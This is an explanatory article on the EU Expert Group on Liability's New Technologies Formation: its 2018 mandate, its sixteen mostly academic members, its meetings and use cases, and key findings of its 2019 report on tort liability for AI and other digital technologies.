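# The New Technologies Formation of the EU Expert Group on Liability: Its Members and How It Worked

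## What was the New Technologies Formation, and what was it asked to do?

The New Technologies Formation (NTF) was one half of the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, a body of outside advisers that the European Commission set up in 2018. Its members, most of them legal academics, met from June 2018 to May 2019. They studied whether Europe's rules on compensation for harm were adequate for artificial intelligence, connected household devices, blockchain and similar technologies. Their one report, *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies* (2019), contains 34 key findings on how EU and national law should deal with the damage such technologies cause. The other half of the group, the Product Liability Directive Formation, advised on a single EU law from 1985.

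The NTF could advise but not legislate. The imprint of its report attributes the contents to the authors alone, and the Commission disclaims responsibility for any use of them. The Commission published the text on 21 November 2019, according to *Report on Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies*, a note by the Irish law firm Mason Hayes & Curran.

### The law the group had to examine

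Tort law determines when one person must compensate another for harm, independently of any contract between them. A cyclist hit by a delivery van has no contract with the driver, so a claim for the cyclist's broken leg is a claim in tort. EU documents often call tort liability "extracontractual liability".

Most tort claims depend on fault. Under fault liability, a cyclist hit by a car wins only if the driver acted intentionally or carelessly, for example by reading messages at the wheel. Strict liability removes that condition. German law makes the keeper of a car strictly liable for accidents, so the keeper may owe compensation even if nobody drove badly. The NTF's report notes that the German legislature deliberately kept this rule when it adapted its Road Traffic Act to automated vehicles. The usual argument for strict liability is that a person who creates a risk for their own benefit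 should pay for the damage it causes.

The burden of proof determines who loses when the facts stay unclear. Suppose nobody can prove whether the van driver was looking at the road. The claim fails if the cyclist bears the burden, but if the law reverses it, the driver must pay because he or she can't prove careful driving. A reversal formally keeps fault liability in place but can change the result of many cases, which is why lawyers who write about AI spend so much time on it.

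Software makes the problem of proof worse, as Maria Lillà Montagnani, who sat on the NTF, and Mirta Cavallo explain in *Liability and Emerging Digital Technologies* (2021). A victim who blames a self-driving car for a crash may have to retrace how the car reached its decision. In a smart home, where devices from several makers exchange data over someone else's network, it may be impossible to tell which component failed. A system that keeps learning after its sale may behave in ways its maker did not foresee, which makes it hard to say what a careful maker would have done differently.

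In 2018 very little liability law was set at EU level. The main exception was the Product Liability Directive (85/374/EEC), which made producers liable for damage from defective products without proof of fault. The injured person still had to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Montagnani and Cavallo call the result "a watered-down version of negligence liability" and add that the directive did not cover the provision of services. That gap mattered more as products came to depend on data feeds and cloud software.

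Otherwise the EU had harmonised only some aspects of liability, for breaches of data protection law and of competition law. A directive required motor vehicles to be insured but left each member state to decide who was liable for an accident. The Rome II Regulation determined which country's tort law courts should apply in a cross-border case.

The choice of country could matter a good deal, as the rules on road accidents show. The NTF's report lists Malta as a country where traffic liability in general depended on fault. Poland relied on fault for collisions, and Spain for damage to property. The Italian regime applied only if a driver was involved, which is a problem for driverless cars. Greek and Dutch law excluded passengers from strict traffic liability, although Dutch insurers had agreed from April 2017 to compensate passengers regardless of liability.

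Despite these differences, Montagnani and Cavallo observe that every member state had a general rule of liability for fault. But countries understood negligence differently, and only some compensated purely economic loss, meaning financial loss without injury or property damage. The situations that attracted strict liability also depended heavily on national tradition. Montagnani and Cavallo worry that such disparities distort competition and obstruct the single digital market.

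Hardly any states had written liability rules specifically for AI. Most that did already allowed automated vehicles on their roads, and some of those only required insurance or referred to the general rules. A review of the Product Liability Directive alone would therefore have missed most of the law that a victim of an AI system might invoke.

### From Parliament's resolution to the call for experts

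Political pressure came first from the European Parliament, which adopted a resolution on civil law rules on robotics on 16 February 2017, asking the Commission to propose legislation on liability for robots and AI. Bertolini (2025) traces the debate back to 2014 and 2015 in *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a study for Parliament's legal affairs committee. According to Bertolini, Parliament wanted binding law on liability, supplemented by voluntary ethical guidelines and codes of conduct. Operators or owners of robots would face strict or risk-based liability and have to insure themselves. A fund would pay victims when nobody could identify a liable party.

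The Commission did not respond with a bill, and Montagnani and Cavallo, whose article covers events up to spring 2020, describe Parliament's request as still disregarded at that point. A series of declarations and studies came in the meantime. In December 2017 the presidents of the Commission, Parliament and Council jointly promised to capture the benefits of AI and robotics while avoiding the risks. In February 2018 Parliament's research service published a study of liability and insurance for connected and autonomous vehicles.

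The expert group also grew partly out of the Commission's review of the 1985 Product Liability Directive. The law firm Cooley (2018), one of whose partners joined the other formation, presented the group as an outcome of that review. The group's two origins help to explain why it had two formations. The directive needed specialist attention of its own, while Parliament had raised a wider question about who should pay for the acts of autonomous machines.

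On 9 March 2018 the European Commission invited applications to the liability group. The same announcement opened applications for a separate body on artificial intelligence, the later High-Level Expert Group on AI, and the two are easy to confuse. The AI group had 52 members and wrote voluntary ethics guidelines, but it was not responsible for liability reform.

The Commission justified the liability group by pointing to the age of the existing law. In its call for experts, quoted in the trade newsletter Product Safety Letter's *EC Wants to Assemble Experts on New Technology* (2018), the Commission wrote that many products now had features that were rare or unknown in the 1980s. It named the Internet of Things, AI and cybersecurity among the challenges. It singled out autonomous systems, which might act in ways that nobody could foresee when they were made or first used, and whose many layers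 of components complicate the question of who is liable.

Applications closed on 30 April. On 25 April, the Commission had published its communication *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*, in which it promised a report by mid-2019 on what the new technologies meant for safety and liability law. It also published a staff working document on liability, in which its staff worked through hypothetical accidents with delivery drones, automated cars and smart homes, and listed open questions for the experts. The staff asked whether liability for AI systems should be strict or depend on fault, who should bear the burden of proof, which kinds of damage victims should be compensated for, and whether the owner of a machine who has to pay a victim can recover the money from the producer. They assigned these broader questions to the NTF and left the concepts of the 1985 directive, such as "product" and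 "defect", to the other formation.

Published accounts disagree about when the group began. The NTF's report dates its creation to March 2018. Bertolini and Episcopo (2021), in *The Expert Group's Report on Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, write that the Commission gave the group its task in May, citing the group's page in the Commission's register of expert groups. The Commission opened the call for applications in March, but it could hardly have settled the membership before applications closed at the end of April. Cooley announced its partner's appointment on 6 June, and two days later the University of Vienna's notice *Expert Group on liability and new technologies* (2018) reported the appointment of one of its professors. March is therefore the launch date, and May is plausibly when the Commission selected the members, though no dated record of its decision confirms this.

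### The mandate and its limits

In the call, the Commission asked the NTF to assess how far existing liability schemes had adapted to "emerging market realities" after the arrival of AI, advanced robotics, the Internet of Things and the cybersecurity problems that come with them. The experts were to judge whether the current rules could still encourage people to take up new technologies, by fostering "investment stability and users' trust", and to recommend amendments if they found shortcomings.

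The Commission wanted rules that would compensate victims and also encourage companies to invest and customers to buy. Those aims can conflict. Victims who go uncompensated lose trust in the technology, but Montagnani and Cavallo warn that an overprotective regime could stifle innovation. The call did not rank the two concerns, so the members had to decide how to balance them.

They had a great deal of freedom in doing so. The Commission told them not to confine their recommendations to existing national and EU instruments, which meant they could propose rules with no precedent in European law. They could ask, for instance, whether an autonomous system should become a legal person that owes damages in its own name. (They did ask, and in key finding 8 they decided that this was unnecessary.)

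The expected product was fairly modest in form, however. *The European Commission has launched a call for experts for a group*, a summary by the European car-parts industry association CLEPA, describes the task as helping the Commission develop principles that could serve as guidelines for adapting EU and national law. The NTF was not asked to draft a directive. The reference to national law is important because most tort law was national and the Commission could not simply rewrite it.

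Three of the Commission's departments, or directorates-general, managed the NTF: GROW (internal market and industry), CNECT (communications networks and technology) and JUST (justice and consumers). GROW alone managed the Product Liability Directive Formation. A second summary, Cyberwatching.eu's *Call for experts for a group on liability and new technologies*, written while applications were open, describes the same arrangement. The extra departments suit the NTF's wider subject, which included digital technology and general private law as well as the market for goods. JUST's name appears on the cover of the finished report.

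Bertolini and Episcopo criticize the breadth of the task, calling it "dauntingly indeterminate" because "AI and other emerging technologies" does not identify a definite class of things. They point out that autonomy ranges from that of a vacuum cleaner to that of an expert system, and that a robotic prosthesis is meant to have none, since it should simply follow its wearer. They would prefer separate rules for separate classes of application, like those the EU and some member states had already begun to write for drones and automated vehicles.

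Part of this objection applies to the Commission, which chose the terms. The NTF adopted the staff working document's notion of emerging digital technologies unchanged. Its members conceded in key finding 4 that no single solution could suit the whole range of risks, but a group with this brief could not easily have restricted itself to, say, cars and surgical robots.

The mandate was much narrower on the type of law. The Commission limited the NTF's recommendations to extracontractual liability and told it to leave aside the corresponding rules on safety and other technical standards. Safety law tries to prevent harm, mainly by setting conditions that a product must meet before anyone may sell it, while liability law determines who pays for harm after it happens.

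Suppose a smart smoke detector fails to raise the alarm, and a fire destroys its owner's house and spreads next door. Safety law covers whether the detector met the requirements for sale, and contract law covers the owner's complaint against the shop. The neighbour, who did not buy the detector, has to rely on tort law. That claim falls within the NTF's mandate, as does any tort claim by the owner against the manufacturer.

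The boundary was not strict, and the members worked close to it. In key finding 7 they acknowledged that contractual liability will sometimes apply alongside tort law or instead of it, and that any reform of tort law has to take this into account. Key finding 24 does not change the content of safety rules, but it would shift the burden of proof to a defendant who broke one, if the damage is of a kind the rule was meant to avoid. Key finding 20 goes further and looks much like a technical requirement, since it would oblige producers to build recording functions into their technology where the records are typically essential for finding out what went wrong. The NTF could still treat this as a liability matter because the records would serve as evidence, and under key finding 22 a victim who could not get them would benefit from a presumption on the point to be proved.

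## Who sat on the New Technologies Formation?

The NTF had 16 members, listed in an annex to the report of the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies. Fifteen were academic lawyers. The other, Finbarr Murphy, researched risk and insurance at an Irish business school. Only four members worked mainly on tort law, and five worked mainly outside both tort law and the private law of the digital economy.

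The annex lists a country after each name, but no post or field. Documents from 2018 and 2019 confirm the positions of Christiane Wendehorst and Teresa Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell. For the others, the table gives the post generally associated with them around 2018, so some titles may be slightly wrong.

| Member | Country label | Post around 2018 | Main field | Earlier work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
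| Ryan Abbott | United Kingdom/United States of America | Professor of law and health sciences, University of Surrey | Patent and health law | *The Reasonable Computer* (2018) |
| Georg Borges | Germany | Professor, Saarland University | Private law and IT law | *Haftung für selbstfahrende Autos* ("Liability for self-driving cars", 2016) |
| Eugenia Dacoronia | Greece | Law faculty, University of Athens | Civil law, including tort | Reports on Greece in the yearbook *European Tort Law* |
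| Nathalie Devillier | France | Grenoble École de Management | International public and private law | None confirmed |
| Marlena Jankowska-Augustyn | Poland | University of Silesia, Katowice | Intellectual property | *Podmiotowość prawna sztucznej inteligencji?* ("Legal personality of artificial intelligence?", 2015) |
| Ernst Karner | Austria | Professor of civil law, University of Vienna | Tort law | *European Tort Law 2016* (2017, co-editor) |
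| Bernhard Alexander Koch | Austria | Professor of civil law, University of Innsbruck | Comparative tort law | *Unification of Tort Law: Strict Liability* (2002, co-editor) |
| Alžběta Krausová | Czech Republic | Researcher, Czech Academy of Sciences | Technology law | *Intersections between Law and Artificial Intelligence* (2017) |
| Piotr Machnikowski | Poland | Professor of civil law, University of Wrocław | Civil law and product liability | *European Product Liability* (2016, editor) |
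| Maria Lillà Montagnani | Italy | Associate professor, Bocconi University | Commercial law and intellectual property | *Il diritto d'autore nell'era digitale* ("Copyright in the digital age", 2012) |
| Marie Motzfeldt | Denmark | University of Copenhagen (probably) | Administrative law | *The Danish Principle of Administrative Law by Design* (2017) |
| Finbarr Murphy | Ireland | Business school, University of Limerick | Finance, risk and insurance | *Semi-Autonomous Vehicle Motor Insurance* (2017, co-author) |
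| Ugo Pagallo | Italy | Professor of jurisprudence, University of Turin | Legal philosophy and robotics | *The Laws of Robots* (2013) |
| Teresa Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell | Spain | Associate professor of commercial law, Universidad Carlos III de Madrid | Commercial law and electronic commerce | *The Legal Anatomy of Electronic Platforms* (2017) |
| Gerald Spindler | Germany | Professor, University of Göttingen | Commercial law and IT law | *Roboter, Automation, künstliche Intelligenz, selbst-steuernde Kfz* ("Robots, automation, AI, self-driving vehicles", 2015) |
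| Christiane Wendehorst | Austria/Germany | Professor of civil law, University of Vienna | Civil law and the digital economy | A German-language study of ownership in the Internet of Things (2016) |

### The tort lawyers

Koch, Karner, Machnikowski and Dacoronia were the tort specialists, and they worked in a fairly small field. Since the 1990s a private network of scholars, the European Group on Tort Law, had compared national rules and looked for common ground. In 2005 it published the *Principles of European Tort Law*, a model text that no legislature has enacted. Koch wrote the commentary on strict liability.

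That chapter dealt with which activities are risky enough to justify liability without fault, a question the NTF would also face. Under Article 5:101 of the Principles, a person who carries on an abnormally dangerous activity must pay for the damage characteristic of the activity's risk. An activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk even when everyone takes due care, and if it is not "a matter of common usage".

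Key finding 9 of the NTF's report resembles this rule but has a wider reach. It recommends strict liability for technologies that, for example, operate in non-private environments and may typically cause significant harm, with no exception for common usage. If heavy delivery robots became common on pavements, an operator could argue that Article 5:101 of the Principles no longer applied to them, but their popularity would make no difference under key finding 9. The group therefore did not simply copy the well-developed theory of strict liability that Koch brought to it.

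Koch had also advised the Commission on a new technology before. In 2007 he led a comparative study for its agriculture department on genetically modified crops, particularly on who should pay when modified material turns up in a neighbour's conventional harvest. The neighbour may be unable to say which field the material came from, much as the victim of a faulty smart home with devices from four or five companies may be unable to say which device was at fault.

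Karner headed the Institute for European Tort Law in Vienna and co-edited its yearbook, in which scholars from each country report on new legislation and court decisions. Dacoronia wrote on Greece for it. This work was useful preparation for a group that had to compare national laws within a year.

Of the members' earlier work on product liability, Machnikowski's was the closest to the NTF's subject. He edited a 2016 volume subtitled as an analysis of the state of the art "in the era of new technologies". It was a project of the European Group on Tort Law, and Koch wrote the chapter on Austria, so the two men had already worked together on how well the 1985 Product Liability Directive still worked.

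The Commission had assigned that directive to the other formation, but three of the NTF's key findings still concern product liability. Key finding 14 shows why a specialist was useful. Under the directive, a producer could escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went into circulation. The directive also allowed a development risk defence, under which the producer was not liable if scientific and technical knowledge at that time made the defect impossible to discover. The NTF rejected the development risk defence for emerging digital technologies. It would also hold producers liable for defects that appear later, as long as they still control the updates.

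### The digital and commercial lawyers

Seven members, the largest block in the group, worked mainly on the private law of the digital economy: Borges, Spindler, Wendehorst, Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell, Montagnani, Jankowska-Augustyn and Krausová. Their careers were rather different, however.

Borges and Spindler were IT lawyers who had already written about liability for machines. Borges published an article on self-driving cars in 2016. In the subtitle of a 2015 article, Spindler asked whether the law needs new categories of liability, a question close to the one the Commission put to the NTF in 2018.

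Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell's background was in commercial law. Her *Résumé*, a Spanish-language CV from about 2019, lists her specialities as international business, secured finance, electronic commerce, crowdfunding and industrial property. Much of her published work concerned an international treaty on loans secured on aircraft and other mobile equipment. She had also worked on tort law and insurance. In 2010 she and Manuel Alba Fernández won a runner-up prize for a paper on the extracontractual liability of credit rating agencies. She was also vice-president of an international working group of insurance lawyers on new technologies and prevention.

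Her research on online platforms was probably more important for the NTF. A platform operator sets the terms on which others deal with each other and may supply none of the goods itself. Similarly, the company that runs a connected product's software may have more control over the product than the person who bought it. The NTF addressed this in key finding 11, which distinguishes the "frontend operator", who decides on the use of the technology, from the "backend operator", who continuously defines its features and supports it.

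Wendehorst had approached the same division of control through property law. In a 2016 study for a German advisory council on consumer affairs, she examined what it means to own a device that depends on someone else's software. When the NTF met, she was president of the European Law Institute, an association of lawyers that drafts model rules for Europe. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell sat on its council, so the group included a second professional network besides the one among the tort lawyers.

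Montagnani and Jankowska-Augustyn specialized in intellectual property, and Krausová worked on the law of AI more generally. In 2015, Jankowska-Augustyn had published a chapter on whether AI could have legal personality, the question the NTF later answered in key finding 8.

### Abbott, Pagallo and the members from other fields

Abbott is a physician and a lawyer. His best-known work before 2018 was on patents, where he had argued that the law should recognise computers as inventors. In the autumn of 2018, while the NTF was meeting, the legal team he led filed European patent applications for two inventions attributed to an AI system called DABUS. His article *The Reasonable Computer*, published in the *George Washington Law Review* months before the NTF first met, is about tort law.

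In that article, Abbott expects machines to cause fewer accidents than people in many jobs, and he reasons that tort law should then not discourage their use. He proposes that a supplier who can show that an autonomous machine is safer than a reasonable person should be liable only for negligence, instead of facing the strict liability that American law would probably impose. A court would examine what the machine did in the particular case, not whether its design was defective. Once machines are safer than people, he argues, courts should also measure a human driver's conduct against the machine's.

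The NTF accepted something like a changing benchmark. Under key finding 19, courts would primarily judge an autonomous system that does a human assistant's work by the standard for human assistants. Once such systems outperform humans, courts would judge them by the performance of comparable technology. But the NTF did not adopt Abbott's concession. Key finding 13 gives the producer's strict liability "a key role", and no finding relaxes that liability because a product is safer than a person. Abbott's membership therefore does not indicate the group's position on the point he had argued most recently.

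Pagallo, a legal philosopher, distinguishes in *The Laws of Robots* between three possibilities that discussions of robot rights often conflate: a robot might be a legal person with its own rights and duties, it might have a more limited legal role, such as concluding contracts on someone's behalf, or it might simply be a source of damage for which a human must answer. For contracts, he revives the Roman law *peculium*, a fund that a master could entrust to a slave for doing business. The master was generally liable for the slave's debts only up to the value of the fund. A similar fund for a robot would give its trading partners some security without exposing its owner to unlimited claims.

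In September 2018, three months after the NTF's first meeting, Pagallo published an article on the legal personhood of robots in the journal *Information*. He rejected full personhood for the foreseeable future but wanted lawmakers to consider new forms of legal agency for AI systems in contract and business law. Personhood was under political debate because the European Parliament's 2017 resolution had raised the possibility of "electronic persons". The NTF likewise saw no need for legal personality in key finding 8. It didn't take up his proposals on contracts, which were outside its mandate.

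Three others also worked mainly outside private law or between fields. The annex lists the Danish member as Marie Motzfeldt, almost certainly Hanne Marie Motzfeldt, an administrative law scholar who studies how public authorities use IT. Her 2017 article describes a Danish principle that authorities must build the requirements of administrative law into their systems from the start. The NTF's "logging by design" in key finding 20 applies a similar idea to evidence, but "by design" was already a common phrase in data protection law, so the NTF may not have taken it from her.

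Murphy had worked on insurance for automated driving. In a 2017 article, he and his co-authors used a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how risk factors depend on one another, to assess the risks of cars that share the driving with a human. Insurers must estimate such risks before setting premiums, and in key finding 33 the NTF considered when insurance should be compulsory.

*Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, a set of slides from 2020, lists the French member, Devillier, with Grenoble École de Management as her employer and international public and private law as her field. The slides do not show when she took up the post.

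The usual description of the members is therefore only partly right. Eleven of the 16 worked in private law, counting commercial and intellectual property law. Four were mainly tort lawyers, and at least four more (Abbott, Borges, Pagallo and Spindler) had published on liability for machines before the group met. None of the 16 held a post in computer science or engineering, so the group relied largely on outside experts for technical knowledge.

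### The balance of countries

The labels in the annex cover 11 of the 28 states that then belonged to the EU. Austria, Germany, Italy and Poland each appear more than once. Five of the 16 members (31 per cent) are labelled Austria, Germany or both, while the two countries had about 18 per cent of the EU's population. The other 17 states, including the Netherlands, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden, had nobody. Of the 13 countries that had joined the EU since 2004, only Poland and the Czech Republic appear.

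Counting the members' countries can overstate the range of their legal knowledge. The list includes the United Kingdom and Ireland, which have common law systems, in which judges developed most of tort law case by case. But Abbott trained in the United States and Murphy was not a lawyer, so the group had no specialist in English or Irish tort law. It had no specialist in French tort law either. This gap matters because French law has an unusually broad rule that makes people strictly liable for damage done by things in their keeping. German and Austrian law mostly confine strict liability to particular risks, such as motor traffic.

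The NTF also tied the operator's strict liability to particular risks. The group's composition cannot establish that this was due to its five members from Austria and Germany. Many other European countries restrict strict liability in a similar way, as do the *Principles of European Tort Law*, on which scholars from many countries worked. The members also looked beyond their own legal systems, and their report discusses traffic liability in Malta and the Netherlands, neither of which had a member in the group.

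The labels also show little about who did the work. The report does not name an author for any chapter, and a member who drafts text can have more influence than several who only comment on it. Wendehorst, for example, was on the drafting committee, according to the European Law Institute's *ELI President Contributes to the Output of the European Commission’s Expert Group* (2019).

### Fifteen names or sixteen?

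One published list of the members leaves out Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell. It appeared on 24 January 2020 in *Expert Report on Liability for Artificial Intelligence in the EU* on CR-online, a German legal publisher's website, and has only 15 names. Otherwise it matches the annex, including the order of the names, the capital letters in the surnames and the two institutional observers. CR-online gives no reason for the difference.

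Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell was certainly a member. Her *Résumé* dates her membership of the "Technologies formation" to June 2018, the month of its first meeting, so an older list can't have missed her because she joined late. The latest events in the CV are from around the middle of 2019, so she probably wrote it before the report came out and did not copy this from the annex. She repeats the claim in a later CV, and the official edition of the report, which carries the EU's catalogue and ISBN numbers, lists her in its annex.

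The list may be shorter because somebody at CR-online dropped a line while copying the names, or because the first version of the report omitted her and the Commission later corrected the annex. There could have been a second version, since CR-online dates publication to December 2019 and Mason Hayes & Curran to 21 November. But sources often give different dates for the same publication, and no correction notice has been found. When Geistfeld, Karner and colleagues later reprinted the report in a book, they mentioned only "very minor adjustments for editing reasons" and did not refer to the membership.

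Another possibility is that an editor mistook the professor's entry for a duplicate of her employer's, since Universidad Carlos III de Madrid appears in both lists as an institutional observer. Nothing confirms this, and the number to use is 16.

### How the Commission chose them

The Commission recruited the members through the open call of March 2018. CLEPA's summary of the call gives no selection criteria, so it is unclear whether the Commission tried to balance countries and disciplines. It is also unclear how many people applied. Half of the members were women, which may reflect the Commission's general policy of seeking gender balance in its expert groups.

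The terms of appointment determine whom a member speaks for. Under rules the European Commission adopted in 2016, an expert group can have several types of member. Type A members are individuals appointed in a personal capacity, who must act independently and in the public interest and declare their interests. Type B members are individuals who represent an interest shared by several stakeholders, such as consumers or insurers. Organisations, national authorities and other public bodies belong to other types. The Commission provided for both Type A and Type B members in its call for the separate High-Level Expert Group on AI.

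The NTF's members were very probably all Type A. The annex lists them as individuals, without employers, and lists the two organisations separately as observers. The report's imprint describes the whole expert group as independent. This evidence is not conclusive, because none of these passages uses the words "personal capacity" and the AI group's call was for a different body.

Announcements by employers are weaker evidence. Cooley announced the appointment of its partner Rod Freeman, but the NTF's annex lists the law firm, not Freeman, as the observer. The University of Vienna's similar report that the Commission had appointed Wendehorst by name therefore does not establish that her appointment was personal. The European Law Institute called Wendehorst its president when it reported on her attendance at the October 2018 meeting, but that was her title and does not mean that she represented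 the institute there.

A personal, or Type A, appointment bars members from acting on instructions from an employer, a client or a government, but it would not have required them to give up outside work. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell's *Curriculum Vitae* lists a position from 2019 to 2021 as of counsel, a form of association short of partnership, at the firm Andersen. The start of that period may overlap with the NTF's last meetings in the spring of 2019.

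## How did the members produce the 2019 report?

The NTF met ten times between June 2018 and May 2019. Its members compared national laws, examined how those laws would apply to six technologies, and discussed draft papers on individual topics. A drafting committee planned how to combine this work into one text.

### The meetings

Notices by the European Law Institute, whose president, Christiane Wendehorst, sat on the NTF, give the agendas of four meetings. One notice covers the October 2018 meeting, *Wendehorst at the EC Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies* (2019) covers the January and February 2019 meetings, and a notice from March covers that month's meeting.

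| Meeting | Known business |
|---|---|
| June 2018 | First meeting |
| 23–24 October 2018 | National legal frameworks on the first day, blockchain and other distributed ledgers on the second |
| 15–16 January 2019 | Presentation on EU cybersecurity law by an official from CNECT, the Commission's digital department; draft reports on insurance and cybersecurity |
| 13–14 February 2019 | Draft reports on redress and damages |
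| 13–14 March 2019 | Draft reports on algorithmic decisions in finance, autonomous healthcare applications and redress; discussion of drones; structure of the final report |
| May 2019 | Last meeting |

Redress is the right of someone who has compensated a victim to recover money from others who share the responsibility. The members discussed a draft on redress in February and again in March, which suggests that the first version needed changes. The drafting committee also presented the structure of the final report in March, while the members were still discussing one of the technologies, drones.

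The institute names only Wendehorst as a member of that committee and does not say who wrote the drafts. The footnotes of the final report cite works by five members (Abbott, Karner, Koch, Machnikowski and Pagallo), but this is weak evidence of authorship, since a member could easily cite a colleague's book.

Official minutes might settle the matter, but none from the NTF's meetings have turned up, and the agendas of the other six meetings are unknown. According to guidance on the website of the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the minutes of Commission expert groups should cover every agenda item and, in principle, let readers understand in detail what positions the participants took.

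### From six technologies to general rules

The members tested existing law on six use cases, which their report lists in a footnote: autonomous cars, smart homes, blockchain and other distributed ledgers, autonomous healthcare applications, algorithmic decisions in finance and other sectors, and drones. Technical experts in each field took part. This was important because the group had no engineers, but the footnote does not give the experts' names or number.

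The members asked what a victim could claim under the national laws they had compared. A patient injured by an autonomous healthcare application would usually have to prove fault, whether the claim was in contract or in tort. Many countries let the patient rely on both, while others require a choice. An investor who lost money through a trading algorithm would also have to prove fault, and might still get nothing in a country whose tort law does not protect purely financial interests. The members found no liability rules specific to blockchain. Some states had passed or were debating laws on matters such as initial coin offerings, in which a company raises money by selling digital tokens, but these laws did not deal with compensation.

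The comparison went well beyond the 11 EU states in the membership list. The NTF had no member from Croatia, but it quoted the Croatian civil code from a book of translated tort statutes that Karner had co-edited. It also listed general rules of strict liability for dangerous activities in Estonia, Hungary, Latvia, Slovakia and Slovenia, which had no members either.

The members then needed tests for deciding whether the results were acceptable, which they set out in key finding 3. Losses should fall on a suitable person, such as whoever controlled the risk or could have avoided the damage most cheaply. Victims of new technology should be no worse off than people harmed in an equivalent situation by human conduct or older technology. Litigation should not be so difficult or expensive that victims' rights are of little use in practice.

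For example, the members compared a surgical robot with a human surgeon. Suppose the robot injures a patient because of a malfunction that nobody could have foreseen, although the hospital and its staff took every precaution. The hospital would be liable for comparable misconduct by a surgeon it employed, so the members thought it inconsistent to leave the robot's victim without compensation.

To move from individual technologies to rules for all of them, the members described seven features that cause problems for liability law: complexity, opacity, openness to later updates and outside data, autonomy, limited predictability, dependence on data, and vulnerability to cyberattack. Most of their recommendations address these features rather than particular devices. For instance, the recording duty in key finding 20 addresses opacity.

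### The finished text

The 34 key findings appear twice in the report, first as a list near the front and later with a commentary under 18 headings. A survey of existing law separates the two. It covers most of the use cases in about three pages and then ten legal topics, from damage and causation to insurance. The commentary is organized by legal concept. Some of its headings, such as those on insurance and redress, match the drafts of early 2019, but none corresponds to healthcare, finance or drones.

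The technologies reappear mainly in the report's 27 illustrations, which are short invented cases. Eight concern automated cars, four surgical robots, four smart-home devices, and four the loss of digital files. Drones appear in one. Blockchain and trading algorithms appear in none, although both were among the use cases and the members had spent a day on blockchain in October.

One possible reason is that these two technologies mostly cause financial loss. As the members noted, strict liability typically applies only to physical harm to people or property, so a victim of a trading algorithm would gain little from the rules on operators that take up much of the report. Of all the use cases, cars contributed most to the result.

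The members also reused material from the Commission's staff working document of April 2018. They credit it for a case about delivery drones in a storm, a case about a small delivery robot that injures a pedestrian, and the smart-home case that illustrates key findings 29 and 30.

### A worked example: the smart home

The Commission's staff had imagined a home in which the smoke detector, the thermostat, the data-analysis application and the internet connection came from different suppliers. A fire breaks out, but the fire department receives no alert. The detector may have malfunctioned, the application may have processed the data wrongly, or the connection may have failed. The application may also have switched off the detector because the detector was using too much energy. A homeowner who sues a manufacturer under the Product Liability Directive has to prove which part was defective.

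The members used a smoke detector as their first illustration of how difficult this can be. Anyone who opens the device can see flawed wiring, but to find an error in the firmware, the software built into the device, an expert has to analyse the code and check whether it suits the hardware. That costs money, and a victim who can't predict the outcome may decide not to sue.

European legal systems differ on who is liable when harm has several possible causes and nobody can prove which one was responsible. Suppose the fire caused €90,000 of damage, and each of three suppliers is equally likely to be responsible. In some countries the homeowner gets nothing, because the case against each supplier is unproven. Under the majority view, all three are jointly and severally liable, so the homeowner can demand the full €90,000 from any one of them but can't recover more than that in total. A newer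 approach makes each supplier liable according to the probability that it caused the harm, here €30,000 each. The homeowner then has to collect from all three and loses a third of the money if one is insolvent.

The *Principles of European Tort Law*, to which Koch had contributed, make liability proportional to the probability of causation. The NTF preferred full liability, but only for suppliers who work together. Key finding 29 applies if two or more persons cooperate, by contract or similarly, to provide parts of a "commercial and technological unit". The victim must show that at least one part caused the damage in a way that triggers liability, but need not show which one. Under key finding 30, courts would decide whether a unit exists by considering joint marketing, how far the parts depend on each other technically, and how specific or exclusive their combination is.

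The NTF's version of the case replaces the fire with a burglary. Company A made the alarm, B made the smart-home system, C installed it, and D provides the software ecosystem it runs on. The alarm does not alert the police. A, B and D have contracts with each other on how their components work together and on marketing. A homeowner who can rule out the installer and any external cause can sue A, B and D together. These three can still escape liability by proving that their unit did not cause the failure.

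An internet provider, E, would normally be outside the unit because smart-home equipment works with any connection, but it would be included if it sold its service as part of a package with the others. Devillier, a member, later used the same case in her slides and summed up the advantage as "no fragmentation of liabilities".

The members justified the rule by comparison with older alarm systems, which usually had one identifiable manufacturer. They saw no reason why a victim should be worse off because several companies now divide the work. They also worried that companies might split up their products artificially to obscure who was responsible. Suppliers who already have contracts with each other can agree in advance how to share the cost of accidents.

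The rule would help less in the original fire case. A homeowner who bought the detector and the thermostat separately, from unconnected makers, would probably have no unit to sue. If the internet connection was just as likely to have failed, the homeowner could not show that the cause lay within the unit.

Suppliers also face a financial risk, since a company whose component worked perfectly may have to pay the whole sum and then try to recover it from its partners. Montagnani and Cavallo discuss a broader proposal to hold everyone who designs, programs or deploys an AI application jointly liable. They see the benefit for victims but warn that the proposal may allocate costs badly and so weaken the incentive to prevent accidents. Key finding 29 reduces this problem because it covers only companies that could negotiate with each other.

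### Votes and disagreements

The report records no vote or dissenting opinion, even on key finding 8, which rejects giving autonomous systems legal personality. The members acknowledged that Parliament's suggestion of an "electronic personality" had been highly controversial. They rejected the idea for practical reasons, arguing that existing persons can generally be held responsible for the harm such systems cause and that a machine without assets could not pay damages.

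The members illustrated the point with a car that is liable in its own name. Somebody would have to pay for its insurance or give it money. If the money was not enough, victims would try to claim from the person who benefits from the car. If it was enough to pay the compensation that existing law provides, the car's legal personality would be a formality.

The members limited this conclusion in ways that may have made agreement easier. They wrote in the commentary that there was "currently" no need for legal personality, and they took no position on company law, such as whether an AI could sit on a board. A member like Pagallo, who wanted lawmakers to consider new forms of legal agency in business law, could accept that. Montagnani was probably content too, since she and Cavallo later wrote that legal personality might create more problems than it solves.

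The lack of recorded dissent does not prove that everyone agreed. According to the news service EUbusiness, the Commission's rules for expert groups let members have minority opinions made public when a group adopts its position by a vote. If the NTF instead talked until nobody objected, a member's remaining doubts would not have been recorded.

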